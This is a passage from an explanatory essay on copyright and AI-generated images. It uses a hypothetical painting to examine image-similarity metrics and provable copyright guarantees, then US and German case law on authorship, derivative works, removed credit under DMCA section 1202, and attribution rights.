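SSCD's lists have 512 entries, but this example uses lists of two. Suppose a copy-detection program gives Lind's painting *The Last Ferry* the list (3, 4). It gives (4, 3) to picture A, the near copy with a blue raincoat and two extra gulls, and (12, −5) to picture C, the market square in Lind's strokes and colours. The score for A is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5), or 0.96. The score for C is (3×12 − 4×5) / (5×13), or about 0.25.

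A program that measures style would produce different lists of numbers. Suppose it gives *The Last Ferry* (3, 4) again, A (12, 5) because the colours are warmer, and C (5, 12).

| Picture | Copy-detection score | Style score |
|---|---|---|
| A, the near copy | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| C, the style match | 0.25 | 0.97 |

Anyone who searched by style would look at C first, although A very probably infringes and C almost certainly doesn't. Picture B, in which the woman with the birdcage faces the viewer, would probably get a low copy-detection score because the man restaged the scene. CLIP might score B highly, but it might do the same for a stranger's photograph of another woman in a red raincoat with a birdcage.

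### Scoring part of a picture

A score for the whole image can miss a small copied element, because the rest of the picture dilutes its effect on the score. Yin and colleagues designed AMCR to find such elements while a diffusion model is making the new picture. AMCR picks regions to check using the model's attention maps, which show how strongly each word of the prompt affects each part of the image. It also adds noise to the artist's picture and then removes the noise, so that it can compare the two pictures at the same stage.

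CLIP then turns the chosen regions into one list, g, and each small patch of the artist's picture into a list of its own, u_j. The score is

S = (1/β) · log Σ_j exp(β · cos(g, u_j))

Increasing the setting β gives the closest patch more influence on the result. Under the rule, a score above a threshold, τ, counts as infringement. Yin and colleagues give no value for τ.

A local score suits the EU's recognisability test better than a whole-picture score, because one recognisable element can be enough to meet the test. But the closest-matching patch may show only a gull or some fog. The method also suits a developer better than an artist who has found a finished picture online, because the artist cannot watch the model make it.

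The team tested AMCR on 4,000 pictures that people had rated for similarity, counting any rating above 4 as infringement. AMCR was right 73.5% of the time, SSCD 43.1%, and a simple pixel-by-pixel distance 28.6%. AMCR also had the highest F1 score, at 0.574, compared with 0.501 for SSCD and 0.443 for pixel distance. F1 combines the share of flagged pairs that were infringing with the share of infringing pairs that the program flagged.

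AMCR's lead is less impressive than it looks. If about 29% of the pairs counted as infringing, a program that flagged every pair would get almost exactly the pixel-distance figures, and one that flagged none would have been right about 71% of the time. On the same assumption, AMCR would have caught roughly six in ten of the infringing pairs, and nearly half of the pairs it flagged would not have been infringing.

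On a second dataset, LAION-5B, AMCR narrowly beat SSCD, with 59.3% accuracy against 57.3% and an F1 of 0.682 against 0.621. Some other figures in that comparison cannot be right. The pixel-distance method is listed with an accuracy of 30.7% and an F1 of 0.573, but no method with that accuracy can have an F1 above 0.47.

### How alike are unrelated pictures?

A similarity score of 0.8 means little without knowing how similar unrelated pictures usually are. Castro Elvira and colleagues gave their CLIP-based program an easy comparison. It passed each test if it scored a painting closer to its own AI version than to a random picture from a different style or context, and it passed 99.4% of the time. The AI versions included radical ones that kept only the concept, such as the cybernetic cockatoo, so the program learned to treat a shared idea as a match. Under copyright law, a shared idea alone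 does not make two works substantially similar.

*Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* uses a more demanding benchmark. For each of 2,500 outputs from Stable Diffusion and 2,500 from an older model, Latent Diffusion, the researchers found the most similar of 2,500 human works on each of three scores, CLIP, SSIM and LPIPS. They also matched each human work to its nearest neighbour in the same style. They flagged an AI picture only if it was closer to a human work than 99% of the human works were to their nearest neighbours. By chance, they expected about 25 flags per model on each score.

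The software flagged no pictures from Stable Diffusion and seven from Latent Diffusion (0.28%), six by LPIPS and one by SSIM. On inspection, all seven were false alarms. LPIPS matched five pictures, mostly single-figure portraits, to a crowded religious scene by Correggio because they shared warm colours and soft textures. SSIM matched a vivid AI picture to a dark painting by Edwin Dickinson, probably because it compares patterns of light and dark and ignores colour.

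With the benchmark, a judge could understand a score as showing that the likeness is greater than nearly all of those between human works in the same style. The benchmark is imperfect because painters repeat themselves and copy each other, and any such pairs among the human works would raise the score needed to call an AI picture a copy.

The paper's main test compares two whole groups of pictures. It adds the average similarity within each group, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. If both groups come from the same source, the result should be close to zero. To check whether a larger result could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the pictures between the groups 500 times and recalculated. AI and human pictures differed significantly in all ten styles tested, and six to ten pictures from each group were usually enough to detect the difference. In another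 study, people could tell the two apart only about 58% of the time.

The researchers take this as evidence that models don't mainly reproduce their training data. That seems right, though a group of pictures can also stand out because of blocky textures or a photographic finish. But the result is little help in a dispute over one output. The researchers write the outputs as a mixture, Q = (1 − ε)·Q_novel + ε·P_training, where ε is the share that the model reproduces from training. If ε is one in a thousand, the outputs as a whole will still test as distinct, but the one picture in a thousand that is reproduced may be a copy of Lind's.

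### Recognising imitated artists

*Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists* (Casper, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested how well Stable Diffusion 1.5 could imitate 70 living artists who published or sold work online. The researchers prompted it for "Artwork from" each artist, then used CLIP to choose the best label for each output from the 70 names and three generic descriptions. CLIP chose the right artist 81.0% of the time. With random names in place of the artists' names, it was right 8.6% of the time, compared with 1.4% for guessing.

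Stable Diffusion read its prompts through a CLIP-style encoder, so CLIP's results may have reflected its own associations with an artist's name more than the artist's style. A second experiment avoided that problem by comparing pictures with pictures. The researchers measured the distance from one real work by each artist to ten imitations of that artist and 690 imitations of the others. For 63 of the 70 artists, the real work was significantly closer to the imitations of that artist. When the researchers assigned the real works to artists at random, the same was true for 16 artists.

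The study's 90% figure is the share of artists whose imitations passed a statistical test. An imitation can pass while looking only slightly more like that artist's work than like anyone else's. Castro Elvira and colleagues later misread the figure, citing the study as showing "90% visual similarity to original pieces".

The results are for an old model, and how well a model imitates an artist can change between versions. Somepalli's team found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 captured the style of the fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski and version 2.1 did not. They learned that the developers had reportedly left his work out of the later training data. An artist could use a similarity score to check whether a developer has removed her work. Such a score is weak evidence of infringement, since copyright rarely protects style. Casper and colleagues argued that liability should take account of a model's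 capacity to imitate an artist, but said they were not trying to automate findings of infringement.

### Near access-freeness

The scores described so far apply to pictures that already exist. Before releasing a model, a developer might prefer a guarantee that it will hardly ever produce a copy. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) proposed such a guarantee, called near access-freeness, in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. Like Dai and Gifford's later experiments, it compares a model with a version trained without the work in question.

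Call the real model p and the protected work C. Let safe_C be a model trained without access to C. The real model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every protected work C and every possible output y,

log₂ [ p(y | x) / safe_C(y | x) ] ≤ k

In other words, access to C can make no output more than 2^k times as likely as it would have been without that access. Adding up all the outputs that are substantially similar to C, a set called V_C, gives the bound:

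p(V_C | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(V_C | x)

If the safe model would produce something like *The Last Ferry* once in a trillion attempts, and k is 10, the real model will do so at most about once in a billion. If k is 40, the bound is more than 1, so it guarantees nothing.

Vyas and colleagues also showed how to build such a model. The developer splits the training data into two parts so that each protected work appears in only one, and trains a model on each part. The combined model gives every output the lower of the two models' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. A picture that only one model has memorised should then be very unlikely, because the other model would almost never make it.

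This guarantee fits the law on independent creation, since a model could have produced any remaining likeness without access to the work. It doesn't cover prompts that contain the work, because even the safe model can then return a copy, and the real model can do the same without breaking the guarantee. Vyas and colleagues accept this limit and compare supplying the work in a prompt to pasting text into a word processor. They also say their method cannot rule out infringement in all settings.

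### Objections and the clean room

Cohen proves that a model can satisfy the definition and still reproduce its training data word for word. One proof relies on repeated prompts. The bound applies to each prompt separately, so each answer can reveal up to k bits of information. A user who asks enough questions can combine the answers and recover the whole training set with more than 99% probability.

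Another proof shows that the two-model method can reproduce a protected work. Suppose each model keeps an index that lists the works in its half of the data by their ideas. A user types the ideas behind one work, with none of its expression. The model that has the work always returns it, so every other output has a probability of zero. The second model gives the work some tiny probability. The method takes the lower of the two probabilities for each output, which is zero for everything except the protected work, so rescaling gives the work a probability of 1. This doesn't contradict the original theorem, because k can differ between prompts and is too large here to be a useful limit. The index is contrived, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may protect people in many ordinary settings, but a guarantee that allows this model is incomplete.

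Cohen reports that legal scholars also object because it's no defence to say that one would have copied the work from somewhere else. Duplicates in the training data therefore weaken this guarantee, as they weaken Dai and Gifford's test.

Cohen's alternative borrows the clean room from engineering, where a team that has never seen a rival's product builds a compatible one from a description of what it does. In the imaginary clean room for a model, the developer removes a protected work and everything that derives from it, then trains again. A user is β-blameless if, working with that model, she would have a probability of at most β of producing something substantially similar to the removed work or to any other protected work absent from the data. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has a probability of at most κ of copying any protected work with the real model. The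 definition covers everything the user does, including a long series of prompts.

Cohen proves that developers can meet this standard under two conditions. They must train with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one item can affect the model. And the dataset must be "golden", meaning that no protected work lies behind more than one item in it. The risk of copying is then at most about

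κ ≈ e^ε · N · β

where N is the number of protected works behind the data and a smaller ε means stricter privacy. With ε = 5, 200,000 works and β at one in a billion, the limit is about 3%. With β at one in a million the formula guarantees nothing. (Cohen suggests that one in a million would be enough for someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk, but the formula requires about three in a billion.)

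Cohen thinks that building a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and that building one large enough to train a major model from scratch is hopeless. The approach is more realistic for fine-tuning. Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless, and Cohen admits having no good argument that people can avoid being unduly influenced by what they have seen.

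### Why a score can't decide the case

Both guarantees depend on already knowing which pictures are substantially similar to the artist's. Cohen takes this judgment from the law rather than calculating it. Software can calculate similarity scores, but it compares everything in a picture, including what a court would filter out.

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) explains that similarity scores can be misleading about infringement in both directions. If a model memorises a generic mannequin that shops use to display T-shirts, its output will match the original almost perfectly, but copyright may protect little or nothing in it. A model can also draw Super Mario in a pose and setting that match no training picture, and that output can infringe even if its copy-detection score is low.

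The threshold causes more trouble, because no single value of τ gives the right answer for every work. Suppose a program gives a score of 0.9 both to a reworked photograph of a white mug and to a reworked version of *The Last Ferry*. In the United States, the first may be lawful because the mug photograph has only thin protection, while the second very probably infringes. A developer could set a different threshold for each work, but would first have to decide how much of each work is original, which is a large part of what the court has to decide.

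Haviv and colleagues suggest that generative models might help identify elements that copyright doesn't protect, because something that appears in many works is probably generic. But Mario also appears in many pictures, and they accept that popularity alone does not end protection. Rarity is no more reliable, since the balletic basketball pose in Rentmeester's photograph was new and he still didn't own the pose itself.

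Language models might do better because they can apply criteria written in words. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) describes ten automated evaluators, designed with EU law in mind, that score texts on features such as character similarity and pastiche. They were more reliable when two texts were very similar or very different than in borderline cases, where a court would most want help. The researchers tested them on pairs designed for the purpose, so the results show that the evaluators apply their instructions consistently, but not whether a judge would agree. The evaluators also used a small model, GPT-5-nano, and a stronger one might do much better at listing which features two pictures share and which are commonplace. Somebody would still have to decide how much copying is too much, which means balancing artists' rights against later artists' freedom.

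### Screening and expert evidence

Scores are still useful when someone has too many pictures to look at. Pizzi and colleagues designed SSCD to draw up a shortlist for a slower check. For *MONET* (2026), a large open collection of training pictures, researchers used SSCD to remove another 5.22 million images after an earlier method had looked for duplicates. SSCD also wrongly matched some different pictures that shared a template. An artist could search for copies of her work in the same way, and a developer could hold back outputs that come too close to a known picture. Haviv and colleagues would treat such results as signals for mitigation, not findings of infringement.

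A similarity score is better evidence of copying in fact, where unprotected details also count, than of substantial similarity. An expert could testify that an output is closer to Lind's painting than 99% of comparable human works are to their nearest neighbours. The expert could also run many different prompts and report how often the likeness returned and how much of the painting each prompt described.

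American federal judges deciding whether to admit scientific evidence under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) consider, among other things, whether the method can be tested and has a known error rate. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* argues that its group test qualifies because the user can set the rate of false alarms in advance. But that rate measures errors in deciding whether two groups of pictures differ, and a judge should ask for the error rate on the point in dispute.

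In the Ninth Circuit, an expert could also use similarity scores in the extrinsic test, ideally after masking the features that copyright doesn't protect. The choice of score would matter, because the man who made picture B could truthfully report a low copy-detection score. Lind's lawyer should then ask how the program handles a restaged scene.

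## When the maker of an AI copy claims original authorship

The man who uploaded *The Last Ferry* might deny copying it and also claim picture A, the near copy with a blue raincoat and two extra gulls, as his own work. He could sign it, register it, and demand that Nora Lind take her painting off the internet. The strength of his claim depends on whether picture A is original, whether a human authored it, and whether he made it lawfully.

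Whether a work is original, whether it has a human author, and whether it uses someone else's material unlawfully are separate questions. A painter who makes a perfect copy of a Vermeer is human and infringes no copyright, but her copy isn't original. A picture generated from a five-word prompt may copy no one's work and still have no human author. Someone who writes an unlicensed sequel to a living novelist's book has done original, human work with material he had no right to use. American law would probably deny copyright to all three works.

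### Skilled copies

Copyright covers what an author adds, so a copyist who adds nothing has no copyright in her copy, however skilled she is. *L. Batlin & Son v. Snyder* (1976) was about a money box in the shape of Uncle Sam. The cast-iron original dated from the nineteenth century, and anyone could copy it. Jeffrey Snyder had a factory make a plastic version and registered a copyright in it. US customs officers then stopped a rival from importing similar boxes. Snyder's box was two inches shorter than the iron one. Its umbrella was part of the figure instead of hanging loose, and the eagle on its base held leaves instead of arrows. The Second Circuit thought these changes trivial and warned that a copyright in such small variations would put "a weapon for harassment in the hands of mischievous copiers".

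In *Bridgeman Art Library v. Corel* (1999), Bridgeman accused Corel of copying its colour transparencies of famous old paintings onto CD-ROMs. The transparencies were meant to reproduce the paintings exactly. Judge Lewis Kaplan, who later wrote the *Mannion* opinion, accepted that such photographs take skill and effort. But he held that an exact photograph of a painting is not original, because the photographer adds nothing to the painting.

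*Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008) extended the point to digital work. Meshwerks made wire-frame computer models of Toyota's cars for advertising. Its staff measured each car and spent 80 to 100 hours correcting the model by hand. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on the Tenth Circuit, wrote that the models were very good copies of cars Toyota had designed, with no lighting, setting or viewpoint that Meshwerks had chosen.

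Picture A has the same problem. The man could claim only what didn't come from Lind: a blue coat, two gulls, a yellow window and a slightly warmer palette. A court could easily call those changes trivial. Someone who uses AI only to sharpen or enlarge Lind's painting has even less to claim.

The law requires little originality, though. In *Alfred Bell v. Catalda* (1951), the Second Circuit upheld copyrights in mezzotint engravings of old paintings because the engravers had made distinct versions and had not tried to imitate the originals exactly. If the man repainted Lind's fog by hand as clouds of his own design, he would probably have added something original, but he would still have to answer the other two questions.

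### What a person has to contribute

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in its January 2025 report that an artist doesn't lose her copyright by using AI as an aid. It also concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give a user enough control to be the author of the output. Each case depends on what the person contributed. The Office added that human authors keep copyright in their own work when it is perceptible in an output. An illustrator who uploads her own drawing can benefit from this rule, but in picture A the perceptible human work is Lind's.

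The best-known court case on human authorship, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, was an easy one because the computer scientist Stephen Thaler named his "Creativity Machine" as the author of the picture he tried to register. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the author must be a human being. It reasoned in part that the Copyright Act measures the length of protection by the author's life and gives certain rights to the author's widow, widower or children. *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The refusal leaves the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning. It also leaves open the claim that a copier is more likely to make, that he is the author and the machine was his tool.

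### Allen v. Perlmutter

In a federal court in Colorado, Jason Allen claims original authorship of *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he made with Midjourney. It won a prize at the state fair in 2022. He applied to register it that September without mentioning AI, and the Copyright Office learned from the press how he had made it.

Allen said he entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney produced four pictures for each prompt. He chose one, asked for variations, and continued until he had an image he found acceptable. He then fixed flaws in Photoshop and enlarged the picture with other software. The Office offered to consider registering his own changes if he disclaimed the rest, but Allen refused. He also declined to reveal his prompts, saying that doing so would be like explaining a magic trick.

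The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) compares Allen to a collector who commissions a painting, turns down several attempts and accepts one. The collector has supplied ideas and approved a result, but the painter is the author. The brief relies on *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), which held that a woman who told programmers what her company's software should do was not an author of the code. A person can be an author without doing the physical work. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), that person was a man who gave a printer detailed directions for a map. But the printer only had to carry out those directions, without changing the map's substance.

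The Office says that Midjourney did much more than the printer. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve quite different pitchers. A request for a happy white bunny with low ears produced several with high ears and one with an ear missing. According to Midjourney's manual, asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. On this view, Allen's 624 attempts weaken his claim, because someone in control of the expression would not have needed so many.

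Allen answers that at least some of the picture reflects his creative decisions. He compares Midjourney to a camera and argues that photographers own their pictures even when luck played a part. He cites a remark in *Alfred Bell* that an engraver whose hand slips at a clap of thunder may adopt the accident as his own. The Office replies that the engraver at least made the slip himself, whereas Allen wants to adopt something that Midjourney produced. Allen conceded that picking one shell on a beach may not make a person its owner.

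The owl pitchers are good evidence that a short prompt leaves nearly all the expression to the model. They are weaker evidence about Allen's prompts, which may have been far more specific, but he can hardly object to that while keeping them secret. His comparison with photography is harder for the Office to answer. A photographer can take six hundred frames of a football match, choose one, and own the copyright in it with little scrutiny. *Reconciling Copyright Originality for Photography and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that this difference in treatment looks incongruous, but argues that courts have become lax about photographs and should examine their originality properly. That would treat the two technologies more alike, but it would also make every photographer's claim slower and more expensive to prove.

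Allen asked for judgment in August 2025, and law professor Edward Lee filed a supporting brief in September, according to Artificial Inventor's *Allen v Perlmutter*. The Office filed its response on 16 January 2026. Law360's case-tracking page, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, lists no ruling.

A ruling may settle less than people hope. The judge reviews the Office's factual findings deferentially, on the record it had, so he could uphold the refusal without deciding what a better prompt might achieve. The Office argues that even if Allen wins, the judge can only tell it to reconsider, not order it to register the picture. Allen could only accept or reject the whole image at each stage. Models released since early 2025 let people edit a picture step by step in plain English, and the Office says the case doesn't concern them.

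Someone who arranges AI pictures can still own the copyright in the arrangement. The US Copyright Office cancelled the original registration for Kristina Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* after it learned that Midjourney had made the images. It issued a new one for the text and for how Kashtanova had selected and arranged the pictures and words on each page. The Office says it has registered thousands of works made with AI on the same basis.

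### Three logos in Munich

A German court considered whether step-by-step editing makes a difference. Two acquaintances had argued about whether copyright covers AI products. One of them generated three logos with AI for his website, told the other where to find them, and warned that he would sue over any unauthorised use. The other man used all three. The court suspected that the two were litigating partly out of academic interest, but they insisted that the dispute was real, and the court heard the case.

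In *On the copyright protection of products created using generative artificial intelligence* (2026), the Munich District Court dismissed the claim on 13 February. It accepted that a person can earn copyright through prompting, including a series of later corrections. But the creative elements in the prompts must dominate the output so much that the whole picture counts as the person's own creation. Choosing among several suggestions, putting in effort, or paying for the premium version of the software isn't enough.

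The first logo, a laptop with a law book floating in front of it, came from a two-line prompt. The prompt for the second, an envelope in front of a building with columns, was 1,700 characters long. Much of it asked for qualities such as "modern, minimal, and distinctly original" and left the shapes and some of the colours to the model. The court thought the prompt was no different from a written order to a human designer.

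The claimant chose the third logo, a handshake with a ringing bell, from four suggestions and then kept asking for changes. He wanted darker skin on the hand with a suit sleeve and lighter skin on the other, then a more feminine hand and a more artistic bell. The court treated these requests as corrections of errors, or as minor and open-ended changes to features that the AI had first designed.

That seems right for the bell, since "more artistic" leaves the art to the model. It is less obvious for the hands. Deciding which hand has the darker skin is a visual choice that a person made, though a small one. A user who specified the shape, position and colour of every part might succeed under this test. The decision comes from a low-level court and binds nobody else, but it suggests that the newer editing tools won't turn their users into authors automatically. (The Düsseldorf judges in the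 diving-dog case also found that the dog school's operator had not shown his cartoon to be a protected work.)

A detailed prompt doesn't help a copier's claim to original authorship much. The most specific possible prompt for picture A would describe the curling wake, the fog and the woman with the empty birdcage, all of which Lind chose.

### Material used unlawfully

Even if the man added something of his own, section 103 of the Copyright Act limits what he can own. Copyright in a derivative work covers only the new material, and section 103(a) denies protection to any part of the work that unlawfully uses copyrighted material.

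After seeing *Rocky III*, Timothy Anderson wrote a 31-page outline for a fourth film and offered it to the studio. Sylvester Stallone then made *Rocky IV*, and Anderson sued him for taking the story. In *Anderson v. Stallone* (1989), the judge held that copyright protected the Rocky characters and that Anderson had used them without permission. His outline therefore had no copyright, so he could not have won even if Stallone had copied it.

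Anderson argued that he should lose copyright only in the parts that infringed. The judge disagreed, because the characters ran through the whole story. The House of Representatives report on the 1976 Act gives an example of each outcome. An unauthorised translation of a novel gets no copyright, because every sentence of it draws on the novel. But the owner of a poetry anthology can sue someone who copies the anthology, even if one of the poems appeared in it without permission, because that poem is separate from the rest.

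Picture A is like the translation, since Lind's composition runs throughout it. Picture B, in which the woman with the birdcage faces the viewer from a quay, is a harder case. If it infringes, the man could argue that the houses behind her are like the other poems in the anthology. He might keep a narrow copyright in the houses if he, rather than the model, designed them, but a judge who followed *Anderson* could find that the woman dominates the picture and deny him any copyright in it.

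As with the dog school's cartoon, the artist could freely use the copy because it would have no copyright, so Lind could print picture A on her own posters.

Section 103(a) applies only to unlawful use. In *Keeling v. Hars* (2015), the Second Circuit held that a stage parody of the film *Point Break* could have its own copyright without the film owner's permission, because the parody was fair use. Section 103(a) also doesn't affect someone who starts with a Vermeer, which is in the public domain.

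### The copier's bind

The man must show control to be an author, but the evidence he uses is likely to show that he copied. Suppose he gives the Copyright Office a saved instruction that reads "keep the wake and the fog, make the coat blue, add two gulls". It shows that he knew what he wanted and got it, but also that he had Lind's painting in front of him and told the model to keep her wake and fog.

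He could instead say that he typed "woman leaving on a ferry with a birdcage" and had never heard of Lind. This would help him on copying, though perhaps not enough, because the model may have drawn on the painting even if he didn't. But he would give up his claim to authorship, because he did not ask for a wake shaped like a question mark or a single lit window and so can't say that they came from him.

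An American defendant may plead inconsistent defences, so his lawyer can put both stories in the same document, but the defendant can't truthfully testify to both. If his application named him as sole author of the whole picture and he testifies that the machine did it, Lind's lawyer will show the application to the jury.

| Picture | Original to him? | Human author? | Lawfully made? | What he could own |
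|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the near copy | Barely, since the changes are trivial | Mostly Lind | Very probably not | Nothing |
| B, the restaged woman | The new viewpoint and setting may be | Only where he controlled the result | Doubtful | At most the parts that use nothing of Lind's |
| C, the market square in her style | Yes, if the choices were his | Not if he only wrote a general prompt | Almost certainly | Whatever he drew, edited or arranged himself |

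The dilemma is severe for picture A because nearly everything worth claiming in it is Lind's. It eases as a user supplies more of her own material. An illustrator who uploads her own sketch and asks for a watercolour version can prove control without proving that she copied anyone. For the same reason, the man has his best chance with picture C if he drew the market square himself before asking for the strokes and colours.

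### Authorship as a defence

Even a valid copyright in new material wouldn't protect the man from Lind's claim, because infringement depends on what he took from her. A translator who works without permission may write every word of the translation and still infringe the novel. Jeff Koons chose the blue paint and bulbous noses for his puppies but still lost to the photographer. Authorship helps a defendant only as evidence that he created the work independently, and someone who uploaded the painting can't show that.

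A registration certificate doesn't give the man permission to use Lind's work. The Copyright Office examines about half a million applications a year and relies on what applicants tell it. In a lawsuit, registration can create a presumption that the copyright is valid and the facts on the certificate are correct, but Lind can rebut that presumption by producing an older painting with the same composition.

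In *Vedros v. The Sterling Group*, a Labrador breeder that had copied a photograph could not claim to have made it, so it argued that a machine could have made it. Nick Vedros, a commercial photographer, had posed a dog with its front paws on a scale while a cat looked on. *Blogger's Photo Republication Isn't Fair Use* (2026), from Eric Goldman's blog, recounts that the breeder put the whole photograph at the top of a 2016 blog post about overweight dogs. The post had 43 views by the time the breeder took the picture down, during the lawsuit.

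The breeder admitted copying the photograph and pleaded fair use. One factor in that defence is harm to the market for the original. According to Reed Smith's *This is not the defense you're looking for*, the breeder argued that the photograph had no meaningful commercial value because an AI program could have generated a similar picture.

Chief Judge Matthew Brann rejected the argument in May 2026 and ruled for Vedros without a trial. He wrote that accepting the argument "would destroy the foundations of copyright law". He added that, under the breeder's reasoning, copyright would protect only works that no machine or human could recreate. The breeder had cited *Thaler*, but that case was about whether a machine can be an author, and it doesn't weaken a human author's copyright.

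The breeder could lawfully have made a new picture of a dog on a scale, because copyright does not protect that idea. When the writer of Goldman's blog gave ChatGPT the court's description of the photograph, the result was good enough for a blog post, although the numbers on the scale were upside down. Vedros's photograph may have been in the training data, which would matter if an output came too close to it. But the breeder copied the file instead of making a new picture. Liang and Lu's proposed test would excuse an output that a model could have produced without the artist's work, but Brann's ruling suggests that a judge would have little patience with that reasoning from someone who copied the file.

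### Errors in a registration

Under section 411(b), a registration certificate is valid even if it contains inaccurate information, unless the applicant knew the information was inaccurate and the Copyright Office would have refused registration if it had known the truth. In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an honest mistake about the law excuses an applicant just as a mistake about the facts does.

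An AI user who sincerely but wrongly believes that his prompts made him the author of every detail may therefore keep his registration for a while. The Court added that judges need not believe everyone who claims ignorance, and that deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowledge. The excuse should become less believable as the Office's policy becomes better known.

For picture A, the man would have to disclose that he worked from an existing painting and that AI generated much of the image. He might be confused about the AI's role, but not about the existing painting if he uploaded it himself. The Office's brief cites *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023), in which a judge invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material someone else had created. Knowingly misstating an important fact in an application is also a crime, but the maximum fine is $2,500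 and only the government can prosecute.

### A cartoon signed "Whamend"

In November 2026 the cartoonist Dave Whamond posted two pictures side by side in *AI is blatantly riping off artists* (Whamond, 2026). He says that somebody took a comic he had drawn in 2021 and changed it slightly, keeping the punchline and the composition. The copyright notice on the copy named the copier, and Whamond's signature had become "Whamend". This is his own account, and he doesn't say who made the copy or how he knows that the person used AI.

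If his account is right, the copier has a poor claim to authorship, since the composition came from Whamond and the changes were slight. The signature may also have violated section 1202 of the Copyright Act, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act added in 1998. Section 1202(a) forbids false copyright management information, such as a title, an author's name or a copyright notice, and section 1202(b) forbids removing or altering genuine information.

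Both parts depend on the copier's state of mind. For false information, he must know that it is false and intend it to help or hide an infringement. For removal, he must act intentionally and at least have reason to know that the removal will help or hide an infringement. "Whamend" may therefore be weaker evidence against him than it looks, because image models often garble lettering and he might not have noticed. A copyright notice in his own name is much harder to explain as an accident.

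The man would defend his signature on picture A by saying that he did make the picture. That defense is weak if his changes are trivial, but it gets stronger as he adds more of his own. With picture B, a court might well find that he infringed copyright but didn't lie about who made the picture.

### Must the copy be identical?

Claims about removed credit have met more resistance when a model made the copy. Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI because Copilot, an AI coding tool, sometimes reproduced their published code without their names or licence terms. In 2024 the trial judge, Jon Tigar, held that section 1202(b) covers identical copies but not merely similar ones (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub*, 2024). He dismissed the claim because the programmers had not plausibly alleged identical copies.

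Groups filed briefs on both sides of the appeal. CCIA (2025), a technology trade group, argued that section 1202 punishes people who remove information from a copy, but doesn't require anyone to add it to every similar work. It said that without the identity rule, the section would become a "dangerous super-copyright". The App Association (2025), which represents software developers, argued that Congress had wanted a law that could adapt to new technology, and that the identity rule defeats this aim.

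The programmers lost in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), which the Ninth Circuit decided on 16 September. The judges accepted that the programmers faced a real enough risk of harm to sue. But they held that Copilot creates new works that never contained the information at issue, so it does not "remove or alter" anything from an existing copy. The judges did not consider the programmers' separate theory about inputs, because the programmers had forfeited it.

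Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomes the result as a refusal to stretch a narrow provision. He writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief on the winning side. The ruling follows the words of the statute, but it also means that when a model returns an artist's picture almost unchanged but without her signature, the signature does not count as removed.

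Lind's position would depend on how the signature disappeared:

- If a text prompt makes a model reproduce *The Last Ferry* unsigned, she would probably lose a claim about removed credit in California, whatever she could win for infringement.
- If the man crops her signature out of a scan before he uploads it, he has removed it from an actual copy. The later output doesn't change that.
- If he uploads the signed painting and the model smears the signature into the waves, the law is unclear. He will say that the output is a new work, and she will say that he started with a signed copy and ended with an unsigned one.

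In the last case, an identity rule would reward the man for adding two gulls, which makes little sense when everything else is the same. A better test would be whether he began with a copy that carried the credit and knowingly used the model to remove it. This test stays close to the statute and wouldn't apply to people who happen to make something similar.

In December 2025, Judge Stein in New York let publishers continue with a claim that OpenAI had intentionally removed copyright information, according to *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025) on Barry Sookman's blog. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that a California judge dismissed a 3D artist's case against Meta over art used for training, but let the artist try again.

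Many illustrators sign their pictures online with a web address instead of a name. The Fifth Circuit (2026) held in August that a web address can count as copyright management information, but only if it clearly conveys the kind of information the statute lists. An address containing the artist's full name should be more likely to qualify than a string of letters and numbers.

### Credit without copyright

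In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the Supreme Court mostly ruled out using trademark law to punish someone who puts his name on an artist's work. Dastar had taken an old television series about the Second World War, whose copyright had expired, cut it to about half its length, and sold it on videotape as its own production. Fox complained that Dastar had misrepresented the origin of the tapes. The Court held that the "origin" of goods means the company that produced the physical objects, not the author of the ideas or expression in them. Otherwise, it said, trademark law would create "a species of mutant copyright law".

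If the man sells prints of picture A under his own name, Lind has to rely mainly on copyright and section 1202. Trademark law is more useful in the opposite case, when someone sells an AI picture as hers. Whamond says this kind of copying angers him most, when people replace his punchline with something offensive and leave his name on the cartoon.

Moral rights, including the right to credit, protect an author's personal connection with a work even after the author has sold the copyright. The American version, in section 106A, covers only paintings, drawings, prints and sculptures that exist in one copy or a signed and numbered edition of no more than 200, and photographs made for exhibition under the same limit. It would stop a gallery from hanging *The Last Ferry* under another painter's name. But it doesn't cover posters, magazine pictures or electronic publications, so it wouldn't help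 the artist much with a copy on a website.

European artists have stronger rights to be credited. German law gives every author the right to be recognized as the author of their work. In the United Kingdom, an artist has the right to be named when someone exhibits or publishes her work, or a substantial part of it, but only if she has already asserted that right. If a British court found that picture A reproduced a substantial part of *The Last Ferry*, Lind could have a claim over the missing credit as well as the copying.

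### Takedown notices against the artist

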